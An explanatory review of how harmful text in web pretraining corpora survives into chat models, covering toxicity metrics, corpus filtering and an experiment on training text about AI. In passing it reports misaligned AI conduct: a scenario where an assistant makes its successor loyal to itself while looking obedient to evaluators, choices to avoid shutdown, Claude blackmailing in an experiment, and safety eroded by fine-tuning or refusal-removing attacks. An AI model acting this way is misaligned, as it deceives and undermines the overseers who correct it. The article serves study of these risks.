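# Harmful behaviour inherited from training data in chat models, and whether later tuning can restore safety

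## How chat models are trained and how harmful behaviour is measured

Chat models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, begin as base models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Some of that text is abusive, hateful or dangerous, including in open collections such as RedPajama. Developers then tune the base model to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. Researchers want to know how much the harmful text still affects the finished chat model's behaviour, and how well the later tuning lasts. They study this mostly by training models on data they control and testing how those models behave.

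A software company might download an open chat model, one whose weights (the numbers that make up the network) anyone may copy, and tune it on ten thousand of its own support conversations. Even if none of those conversations contains anything offensive, the tuned model may say something harmful to a customer. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case, in which the maker of a chatbot for high-school students trusts the original model's safety and takes no precautions while tuning it. If the tuning has weakened that safety, the maker may first learn of it from a student.

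### From web text to a customised assistant

In pretraining, the developer cuts the pretraining corpus into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. The quantity to bring down is the next-token loss:

$$L_{\text{pretrain}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability under the weights $\theta$. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula applies equally to harmful and harmless text, so if a forum thread in the corpus continues with a slur, the loss falls when the slur becomes more probable.

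Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give an unusually complete account of training, because their employer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data for every stage. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a short stage on long documents. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, these three stages took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine. They deliberately included some instruction data in midtraining, so the distinction between a base model and a chat model is less sharp than the terms suggest.

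Post-training is the developer's name for all the tuning that comes next. It usually opens with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on pairs of requests and good answers. The loss is minus the log-probability of the target answer given the request:

$$L_{\text{tune}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, u_i)$$

In each of the $m$ examples, $u_i$ is the user's request, $a_i$ is the target answer, and $s_i$ is the system prompt, a standing instruction from whoever runs the model. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this is the pretraining loss computed only over the answer's tokens. Safety tuning at this stage uses more examples of the same form, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, reused the Olmo 3 instruction mixture and counted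 150,000 safety examples among its 2.15 million conversations, or about 7%.

Preference tuning uses judgments by a person or another model about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model on these judgments, then adjusts the chat model until its answers earn high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Developers order these stages differently. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while the open model Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage.

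In further fine-tuning, the software company trains the finished chat model on its own conversations, minimising the instruction-tuning loss again. That loss has no term for the model's existing safety, and it covers refusals only if the company's data contains some. This is called benign fine-tuning when the data contains nothing harmful and nobody intends to weaken safety.

Many companies save money on tuning by using low-rank adapters (LoRA), a method from *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). The method freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the tuned model uses $W + BA$. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, this shrank the file that stores the result of tuning from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

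### Four kinds of harm

"Harmful behaviour" covers at least four different things, and treating evidence about one as evidence about the others causes a lot of confusion.

Toxic language is rude, hateful or abusive wording, and models can produce it even when the prompt is harmless. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) identified sentence openings that led every model tested to produce highly toxic text, and some were as innocent as an unfinished phrase ending in "full of".

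A model complies with a harmful request when it agrees to do what the user asks, even if the text it writes is polite. For example, a user might ask for an email that will trick pensioners into giving up their bank details, and the model writes a convincing one.

A model can make a misaligned choice even when the user means no harm. In one of Tice and colleagues' test scenarios, an AI assistant must design its own successor. The aligned choice is to build in the goals its developers specified. The misaligned choice is to make the successor loyal to the assistant's own values while having it look obedient to evaluators.

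Dangerous knowledge is a capability. A model that could explain how to grow a pathogen has that knowledge even if it always refuses to do so. Conversely, a model may comply with a request for bomb-making instructions but get the chemistry wrong.

A classifier built to detect toxicity can miss compliance with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful instructions, and the harmful answers to them, through Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that much of this research relies on. It flagged 4% of the instructions and 17% of the answers, while a GPT-4 judge with a written usage policy in its prompt flagged all 100 examples. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, however, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores of Perspective and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. Their texts were continuations of web documents, sampled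 so that half were likely to be toxic, and open abuse probably triggers both classifiers. They still concluded that the two tools capture distinct concepts, with Llama Guard better at detecting subtle unsafe content and Perspective better at detecting explicit slurs and derogatory language.

Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in the Olmo 3 mixture deal mostly with misuse and toxicity, and have little to do with misaligned choices by the model itself, such as deception or power-seeking. A developer could tune on all of these examples and see toxicity and compliance with harmful requests fall, yet learn almost nothing about how the model would treat its successor.

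### How researchers put numbers on it

For toxic language the standard test is still the one from Gehman and colleagues. They took 100,000 sentences from web text, cut each in half, and had models continue the first half 25 times. Perspective scored each continuation from 0 to 1. Expected maximum toxicity is the average, over all prompts, of the highest score among a prompt's continuations:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \max_{i \le K} \; t(c_{p,i})$$

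where $P$ is the set of prompts, $K$ the number of continuations, $c_{p,i}$ the $i$-th continuation of prompt $p$, and $t$ the classifier's score. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation at 0.5 or above. The base version of GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 0.50 on prompts that were not themselves toxic.

Both measures describe a model's worst output, so both rise with the number of continuations sampled per prompt, $K$. If each continuation had a 2.7% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be about 0.24 with ten continuations and 0.50 with 25. Jain and colleagues used ten continuations and much longer prompts, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Gehman and colleagues. They also report average toxicity, the mean over all continuations, which does not grow with $K$.

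Researchers usually measure compliance by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get around a refusal, but unaltered requests count as attacks too, and studies of tuning often test only those. A person or a program must judge whether an answer fulfils the request. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. They gave GPT-4 the policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and asked it to score the answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

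A small example, with invented numbers throughout, shows how the measures behave. A model writes four continuations for each of two prompts:

| Prompt (invented) | Toxicity scores | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.7 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.5. Toxicity probability is also 0.5, because one of the two prompts produced a score above the threshold. Average toxicity is only 0.225, and seven of the eight texts are harmless. Suppose the same model then answers ten harmful requests, and a judge scores the answers 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The harmfulness rate is 10% with a cutoff of 5 and 30% with a cutoff of 3.

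Real data show the same sensitivity. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight evaluators from earlier papers on the same outputs from two Llama models and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. The evaluators also differed on whether the older or the newer model was more vulnerable. OpenAI's moderation tool, which scored each answer without the request, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. On one judge's five-point scale, counting every score of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the 5s, as Qi and colleagues do, gave 1.3%. A looser cutoff could therefore only raise the harmfulness rates that Qi and colleagues report.

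Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat any such rate as an estimate that depends on the choice of requests, the criterion for success and how many tries each request gets. They say that comparing two rates when these differ is like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

The numbers are still useful for detecting large differences. Wan and colleagues also compared two attacks: one adds a computed string of characters to the request, and the other removes the pattern associated with refusal from the network's internal activity. The second attack scored 58 to 91 percentage points higher under all eight evaluators. Changing the evaluator will not erase a jump from almost no compliance to compliance with most requests, but it may well erase a three-point gap between two papers.

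### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

Perspective's designers defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion". In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool. Perspective over-flags text that merely names a minority ("I am a gay man" was an early example), African-American English, slurs that a group has reclaimed, and replies that argue against hate. It also misses hate that relies on background knowledge instead of bad words, a weakness that *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes for standard toxicity classifiers generally. Perspective gave an abusive word in Hindi a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

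Long documents are even harder to classify. Perspective reads only the first 501 characters of its input, so Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, split 491 expert-labelled web pages into pieces and gave each page the score of its worst piece. Perspective found only 51% of the harmful pages, and 80% of the pages it flagged were harmful. They add that classifiers of this type can mistake an article on suicide prevention for one that promotes self-harm. Language models used as classifiers can also flag harmless text. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) documents that GPT-4o labelled harmless comments as toxic across three datasets.

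Gehman and colleagues checked 100 web texts and 100 GPT-2 texts by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web texts and 80% of the GPT-2 texts, which is decent for comparing averages. Comparisons over time are less reliable because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing each change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of the RealToxicityPrompts set in which the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Some developers also used Perspective both to filter the pretraining corpus and to grade the resulting model, so the grade misses whatever the filter missed. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to rerun the old tests.

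### What it means to inherit a behaviour

A toxic chat model with a toxic corpus behind it proves little about where the toxicity came from, because the tuning data could have supplied it. Inheritance, in the sense that matters here, is a counterfactual: a behaviour of the tuned model that would be weaker or absent had the corpus been different and the tuning the same. Write $h(C, D)$ for the rate of some harm in a model after pretraining on corpus $C$ and tuning on data $D$. The part that the model inherits from a body of text $X$ within the corpus is

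$$h(C, D) - h(C \text{ without } X,\; D)$$

To measure how one kind of text in the pretraining data affects a chat model's behaviour, researchers have to pretrain two models from scratch that differ only in whether the corpus contains that text, tune them identically, and give both the same test. Tice and colleagues did this for writing about AI systems, with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeated text from the rest so that both models trained on the same amount. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor, which would cost about $40,000 at the hourly price that Ettinger and colleagues assume. A run at the size of a leading commercial model would cost many times more.

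Experiments that need less compute can answer other questions. Testing a base model and then its chat version shows what post-training changed, while varying the tuning data $D$ with the corpus held fixed shows what that data contributed.

If a harm rate falls after safety tuning, the harmful behaviour may have been either suppressed or removed. Suppressed behaviour no longer shows but returns easily, as compliance with harmful requests did when Qi and colleagues tuned on ten harmful examples. If the behaviour has been removed, the model would have to learn it again from the start. Durability is how much of a model's safety remains after further fine-tuning. The software company can measure it for its own model by putting the same requests to the model before and after that fine-tuning, with the same system prompt, judge and cutoff.

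## How much undesirable text open web corpora contain

Researchers can trace a chat model's behaviour back to its pretraining corpus only if they can read the corpus, and most developers keep theirs private. When Meta published its first LLaMA models in 2023, it described each of the seven data sources in about a paragraph and released none of the data. The company Together AI and several universities used those descriptions to recreate the dataset and released the result as RedPajama.

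### RedPajama and the models trained on it

*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes two very different datasets of that name. Version 1 imitates the mix of LLaMA's training data and contains 1.2 trillion tokens. About 87% of it is web text, with 878 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and 175 billion from C4, an older cleaned extract of the same archive. The rest is code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

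Weber and colleagues had to guess parts of the recipe because Meta had not said which Common Crawl snapshots it used or given details of its quality classifier. They took five snapshots and scored each page by its perplexity, which measures how badly a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the text. They discarded the group of pages with the highest perplexity, then used a classifier to remove pages too unlike those Wikipedia cites. Neither step checks for abuse, pornography or other harmful content.

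RedPajama version 2 covers 84 Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2023 in five languages, with 113 billion documents and more than 100 trillion tokens. It keeps the high-perplexity pages that version 1 leaves out. For the better-ranked half of the tokens, Weber and colleagues publish 46 "quality signals" per document, such as the share of words in capitals or the amount of repeated text. Two of the signals concern harmful content: how many terms from a list of obscene words the page contains, and whether its domain is on a public list of blocked sites. Users decide what to remove, so two models "trained on RedPajama" may have seen very different amounts of harmful text.

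In May 2023 the project released the RedPajama-INCITE models, which have 3 or 7 billion parameters and were trained on version 1. Each size has a base model, an instruct model for standard language tasks and a chat model. Together AI's *Releasing 3B and 7B RedPajama-INCITE family of models* (2023) reports that the smaller chat model was tuned with three passes over equal parts of Dolly 2.0, an instruction dataset from Databricks, and OASST1, a set of conversations from the Open Assistant project. Both the corpus and the tuning data are public, so a researcher who gets an abusive answer from the chat model can search them for its likely source.

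### Counting harmful pages

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, made an early attempt to measure undesirable text in Common Crawl itself. They took 1% of the files from a late-2020 snapshot, which left 5.8 million pages after language filtering, and looked for hate speech in three ways. A neural classifier trained on social media posts flagged 5.24% of pages, and an older statistical classifier trained on tweets and forum posts flagged 4.02%. A list of hateful words and phrases flagged 17.78% of pages when one match was enough, 6.38% when at least three were required, and 1.16% when at least ten were. They searched for sexual content only with a word list, which flagged 2.36%, 1.36% and 0.73% of pages at the same cutoffs.

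The three methods partly flagged different pages, even though their estimates of hate speech were close. The word list picked up racial slurs, the statistical classifier also picked up debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages flagged by the neural classifier were pornographic pages that mentioned violence against ethnic groups.

Luccioni and Viviano also tested perplexity filtering, the method used for version 1 of RedPajama. In the third of pages that looked most like Wikipedia, the share with three or more sexual terms fell from 1.36% to 0.42%, but the share with three or more hateful terms barely changed, from 6.38% to 6.19%. The filtering probably removed much of the pornography from RedPajama but left most of the hateful text.

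Mendu and colleagues tried to separate pages about harm, such as a news report on a riot, from pages that do harm, such as one that urges violence against an ethnic group. They call the first kind "topical" and the second "toxic". The toxic label covers health disinformation, guides to buying drugs online and pages that romanticise suicide, as well as abusive language. They used a long GPT-4o prompt to classify a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl that is newer and much larger than C4.

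| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic, any category | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical, any category | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

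A page can fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than their totals. Cleaning clearly reduces sexual content but has much less effect on other categories. FineWeb even has a larger share of toxic pages about self-inflicted harm, mostly extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts, than the raw archive. One likely reason is that the cleaned corpora contain fewer shopping pages and more news and health pages. That would also explain why FineWeb has nearly three pages that discuss harm for every harmful page.

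On the same 491 expert-labelled pages used to test Perspective, 87% of the pages the prompt flagged as toxic were toxic, and it caught 79% of all the toxic pages. It caught the smallest share for ideological harm, at 57%. For hate and violence it caught 61%, and it often misclassified pages that only report what a hateful person said. The labelled pages disproportionately covered harmful topics, so the error rates on a random million pages may differ.

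Published figures for hate in Common Crawl run from 0.2% to 6.4%. Correcting for the prompt's measured errors would raise the lower figure only to about 0.24%, so missed pages can't explain the gap. Most of it probably comes from definitions. Mendu and colleagues count a page as toxic only if it promotes hatred, while a word list flags any page with enough matches, including a history of slavery. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found that "married to" and "of white" were among the five most frequently matched entries in a refined version of the same hate lexicon. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of pages that promote hatred, and the higher ones are closer to a count of pages that contain hateful vocabulary.

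Small percentages still amount to a lot of text. If 3.9% of pages are toxic and those pages are of average length, a corpus of one trillion tokens contains

$$0.039 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 39 \text{ billion}$$

tokens of toxic pages. All of Wikipedia in version 1 of RedPajama comes to 24 billion. Page length matters here, though. In version 2, the documents least like Wikipedia average about 850 tokens and the others about 1,500. If toxic pages were as short as the first group and all other pages as long as the second, the count would drop to about 22 billion. Either number includes every word on a flagged page, even if only one paragraph is harmful.

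Sampling can miss rare material, so Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built an engine to search whole datasets. They indexed the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of a filtered FineWeb-2, the multilingual sequel to FineWeb, and searched them for entries from a dictionary of slurs and insults. Exact-phrase searches for the 53 German entries averaged about 7,600 hits each. This average can't be converted into a share of harmful pages because it counts hits per search term.

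Counting words is an unreliable way to measure undesirable text because searches also match harmless pages. The top results for the German for "shut your face" included a parody encyclopedia and a shop selling a band's coffee mug. In an English dataset, a search for a term that mocks transgender people as trend-followers returned an essay arguing against its use and an investment firm with a similar name. A search for "vaccines cause autism" returned anti-vaccine sites and pages refuting the claim.

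Mendu and colleagues studied only English. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used token statistics to look for polluted Chinese web text in 11 open corpora and six Common Crawl snapshots from 2021 to 2026. Pollution was widespread, but some corpora had far more than others. Its content also changed over the years, so a filter built for one year's web may miss later pollution.

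### How filters choose what to remove

Corpus builders have three main tools, as *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) sets out: lists of web addresses, lists of words, and trained classifiers.

An address filter checks a page's URL against a list of banned sites without analysing the text, so it takes very little compute. RedPajama's blocked-site signal uses the UT1 list, which is hosted by a university in Toulouse. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that the developers of a small German model for phones used the same list to exclude adult sites, malware, phishing and fake news. The builders of RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models, banned 4.6 million domains and also scored the words in each address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that they ignored the text when filtering adult pages because classifiers tend to remove too much writing from minorities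 and word lists tend to remove too many legal and medical pages. Ettinger and colleagues applied the word lists from RefinedWeb and FineWeb to the addresses of 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents, which removed roughly 1% of the documents.

The weakness of banning whole domains is that harmful text also appears on ordinary sites. Mendu and colleagues give a Reddit thread as one example of a toxic page, and a domain ban could catch it only by removing all of Reddit. The Allen Institute for AI instead filtered by forum when it built Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, and excluded 26,123 Reddit forums that were banned or adult.

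C4's builders used a simple word filter that dropped every page containing any entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the entries matched most often were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". "Dick" is also a man's name, and "sex" appears in plenty of legal and medical writing.

Dolma filters toxic text with a fastText classifier, which is trained on comments that people have labelled. The classifier learns which words tend to appear in toxic text and gives each new sentence a score, and the builders remove sentences that score above a threshold they choose. *Dolma* (2024) reports that a threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content, while a threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. The stricter threshold generally gave better results on standard benchmarks, but it left too little text, so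 the builders chose the looser one. Because the share a filter removes depends so much on the threshold, it is a poor guide to how much harmful text a corpus contained.

Many corpora also pass through quality filters, but well-written text can still be harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one quality classifier to prefer text like Wikipedia and another to prefer pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences therefore made up a slightly larger share of the text after either filter was applied.

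### What the filters wrongly remove

To see whom filtering affects, Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They identified the people named in the documents, looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, and ran seven filters over the sentences or documents that mentioned these people. Their "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in the West such as African Americans.

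| Share of mentions removed | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hate lexicon | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check, a classifier | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
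| Quality, Reddit links | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Every filter aimed at harmful text affected a group of women most, and C4's word list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men. Part of this gap comes from the filter removing pornography as intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women it removed was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common in the unfiltered text. Whatever the reason, the training text then contains fewer mentions of women. The study covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it doesn't measure how filtering affects writing about everyone else.

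The filters also flagged different sentences as harmful. Of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, profanity-check flagged only 35.8%. A developer who swaps one for the other gets a different corpus, even if both remove about the same amount of text.

A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, whose gender matches their sex at birth. It flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. These are shares of flagged sentences, so they don't measure how much of all writing about transgender people the list would delete. The hate lexicon flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people than of those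 mentioning cisgender people, because it lacks slurs aimed at transgender people.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged, including one on how to scrape and examine a wart, which Dolma's classifier had marked as toxic. The filters probably do better than this on ordinary text, because the sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The figure is also only a rough guide to what most people would keep, because it reflects the judgments of just two readers.

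Filters also miss harmful text. Among 257,210 sentences that all four filters had passed, a safety classifier called MD-Judge put 2,948, or about 1.1%, in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups. Some of those are surely false positives, since the students wanted to keep most of what the safety classifiers flagged too.

### Which corpora come with measurements

Among recent open corpora, some of the best safety documentation comes from smaller projects in languages other than English. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus of 320 billion tokens with a toxicity score on every document. Its builders moved documents scoring above 3 into a separate public subset, so others can study what was left out. *The German Commons* (2025) reports scores for 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, covering five kinds of toxicity, each on a scale from 0 to 7. No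 paragraph scored above 3, and on average 95% scored 0.

That German result may slightly understate the amount of undesirable text. The scores come from Celadon, a classifier designed for old, badly scanned public-domain texts, and the German corpus includes web pages. *Common Corpus* (2025), which used Celadon to filter its own data, warns that the classifier may not work on web text without adaptation.

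Other projects publish a filtering method but no overall measurement of undesirable text, or publish neither. *Apertus* (2025), on an open Swiss model covering more than 1,800 languages, lists toxicity filtering among its steps, and the developers released the code to rebuild the data. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) states that its builders applied no content filter and that users should apply their own. The 450-billion-token mix in *OPEN-1B* (2026) is about 80% web text, and the developers relied on the quality filtering already applied to its public sources. The three filters they added cover educational value, the licence and size of code files, and empty documents, but not harmful content.

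Large developers disclose less about filtering than they used to. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones describe filtering in general terms, if at all. Google's report on Gemma, for example, covers it in one short paragraph. The reviewers found no mention of filtering pretraining data for harmful content for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

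## What survives from pretraining into the chat model

The usual argument that chat models inherit harmful behaviour from the web has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The pretraining corpus contains harmful text.
2. The base model learns from that text to produce more of it.
3. Tuning does not erase what the base model learned.
4. Therefore some of the chat model's harmful behaviour comes from the corpus.

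Counting pages can show that the corpus contains harmful text. If a base model produces similar text, that is strong but not conclusive evidence that it learned from the corpus, because it has had no other training. Launay, Tommasone and colleagues (2021), in *PAGnol*, first trained a French model on OSCAR, a web corpus whose builders selected pages by language but not by quality. They found that the opening "Bonjour je suis" ("Hello I am") often led the model to produce pornographic text, although they cite an estimate that only 0.5% of OSCAR's French text is explicit. They then switched to CCNet, a corpus filtered to resemble Wikipedia, but did not report how often each version produced such text, so it is unclear how much the switch helped.

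To show that a behaviour survived tuning, researchers need to compare chat models that differ only in their pretraining corpus. Observing one chat model isn't enough, because the behaviour could have come from the tuning data.

Developers sometimes attribute harmful behaviour to pretraining data without comparing models trained with and without that data. In Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company says it believes the original source of Claude's blackmail in an experiment was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and that its post-training at the time made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Anthropic knows its own training data and may well be right, but in the quoted statement it doesn't mention any version of Claude trained without such text.

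### An experiment with text about AI

Tice and colleagues compared four main versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed in their training text about AI systems. They pretrained each version on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The unfiltered model got the ordinary text, and the filtered model got the same text without most mentions of AI. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of all tokens. The AI systems misbehave in one model's documents and behave well in the other's.

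The filter removed every page with a term such as "OpenAI", "large language models" or "HAL 9000", and every page that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". Some of these pages were stories about evil machines, but many were ordinary articles on software, biology or government.

The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two options. The misaligned option always offers the AI something useful, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. Tice and colleagues based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts, and for these they generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The documents were news reports, research papers, science fiction and film summaries that show an AI in a similar situation picking one option and explain why it avoided the other. The researchers wrote no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions,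 which came from textbook chapters, so these test whether the effect extends to new scenarios.

All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The chat figures below were measured with the system prompt "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". The table includes four more models that got the synthetic documents only late in training, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens of training after it.

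| Share of misaligned choices | Base, article questions | Base, held-out questions | Chat, article questions | Chat, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned stories throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned stories in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Misaligned stories after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
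| Aligned stories throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Aligned stories in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 14% | 13% |
| Aligned stories after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

In the base models, the results mostly fit the inheritance argument. Ordinary text about AI raised the misaligned rate from 31% to 45%, and the increase was slightly larger on the held-out questions. Adding misaligned stories throughout training raised the rate slightly further on the article questions but not on the held-out ones. Adding aligned stories had a much bigger effect than filtering.

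About two thirds of the difference between the unfiltered model and the model trained with aligned stories throughout survived tuning. The effect of ordinary text about AI is less certain. On the article questions, the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models shrank from 14 points to 6 after tuning. It was 4 points with no system prompt and 10 with the prompt "You are an AI assistant". Changes in question wording alone give each rate a standard error of one to two points, so the smallest of these gaps could be noise.

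The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position. Each question appears in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. This bias probably pushed the unfiltered model's rate up towards 50% and exaggerated the gap between its rate and those of the other models.

### More bad stories, better behaviour

The model that saw misaligned stories throughout pretraining was the worst of the four main base models, yet after tuning it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. The difference appeared under every system prompt and on the held-out questions too. Subtracting the unfiltered model's rate from this model's gives the inheritance from these stories:

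$$20.9\% - 33.5\% = -12.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the chat model had inherited the base model's behaviour in weaker form, the result would have been positive. A developer who tested only the base models would have predicted the wrong order.

The same kind of stories had the opposite effect when they came late in training. Models that got them during or after midtraining made misaligned choices 42% to 43% of the time after tuning, against 34% for the unfiltered model. These models saw only about a tenth as many of the stories as the model that got them throughout training, so the quantity of misaligned text can't explain the results. They can also be compared more cleanly with the unfiltered model, because they started from the same pretraining checkpoint. The model with misaligned stories throughout came from a separate pretraining run, and Tice and colleagues did only one run per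 corpus. Some of its advantage may come from chance differences between runs or from the unfiltered model's position bias.

Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target bad behaviour more easily if the model was exposed to it early, and other experiments with deliberately bad pretraining data support this idea. It may not be the whole explanation, because this model's misaligned rate dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before any post-training and while it was still getting misaligned stories. Tice and colleagues call this drop unexpected and cannot clearly explain it. Another possibility is that the stories taught the model about both options, because each one explains why the AI rejected the aligned choice.

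The late stories are therefore the best evidence here that bad text can make a chat model worse. Inserting them in midtraining raised the base model's misaligned rate by 22 points. Tuning reduced that increase to about 9 points, even though its safety examples mostly dealt with other kinds of harm.

Better tuning might have removed more of the misaligned behaviour. Tice and colleagues ran the same test on OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size with no added stories about well-behaved AI. With the same system prompt, it made misaligned choices 7.7% of the time, versus 9.3% for their own model with such stories throughout. The two models also differ in pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning, but it shows that a developer can reach a low rate on this test without adding these stories to the corpus.

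Tice and colleagues also tested whether further fine-tuning would bring back the base models' behaviour, by training the chat models on 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels. This was a mild test, since the multiple-choice questions came from the midtraining data. When they instead tuned the four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four gave broadly misaligned answers, an effect called emergent misalignment. The aligned stories gave no consistent protection against it.

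### How far the effect reaches

Picking one of two letters is a poor imitation of what deployed models do. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their models were too weak for tests with long tasks or tools and that they left out reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use heavily. Their training documents also closely resembled the test questions. In a side experiment, a different sort of good example, including *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than documents about the kinds of situation in the test.

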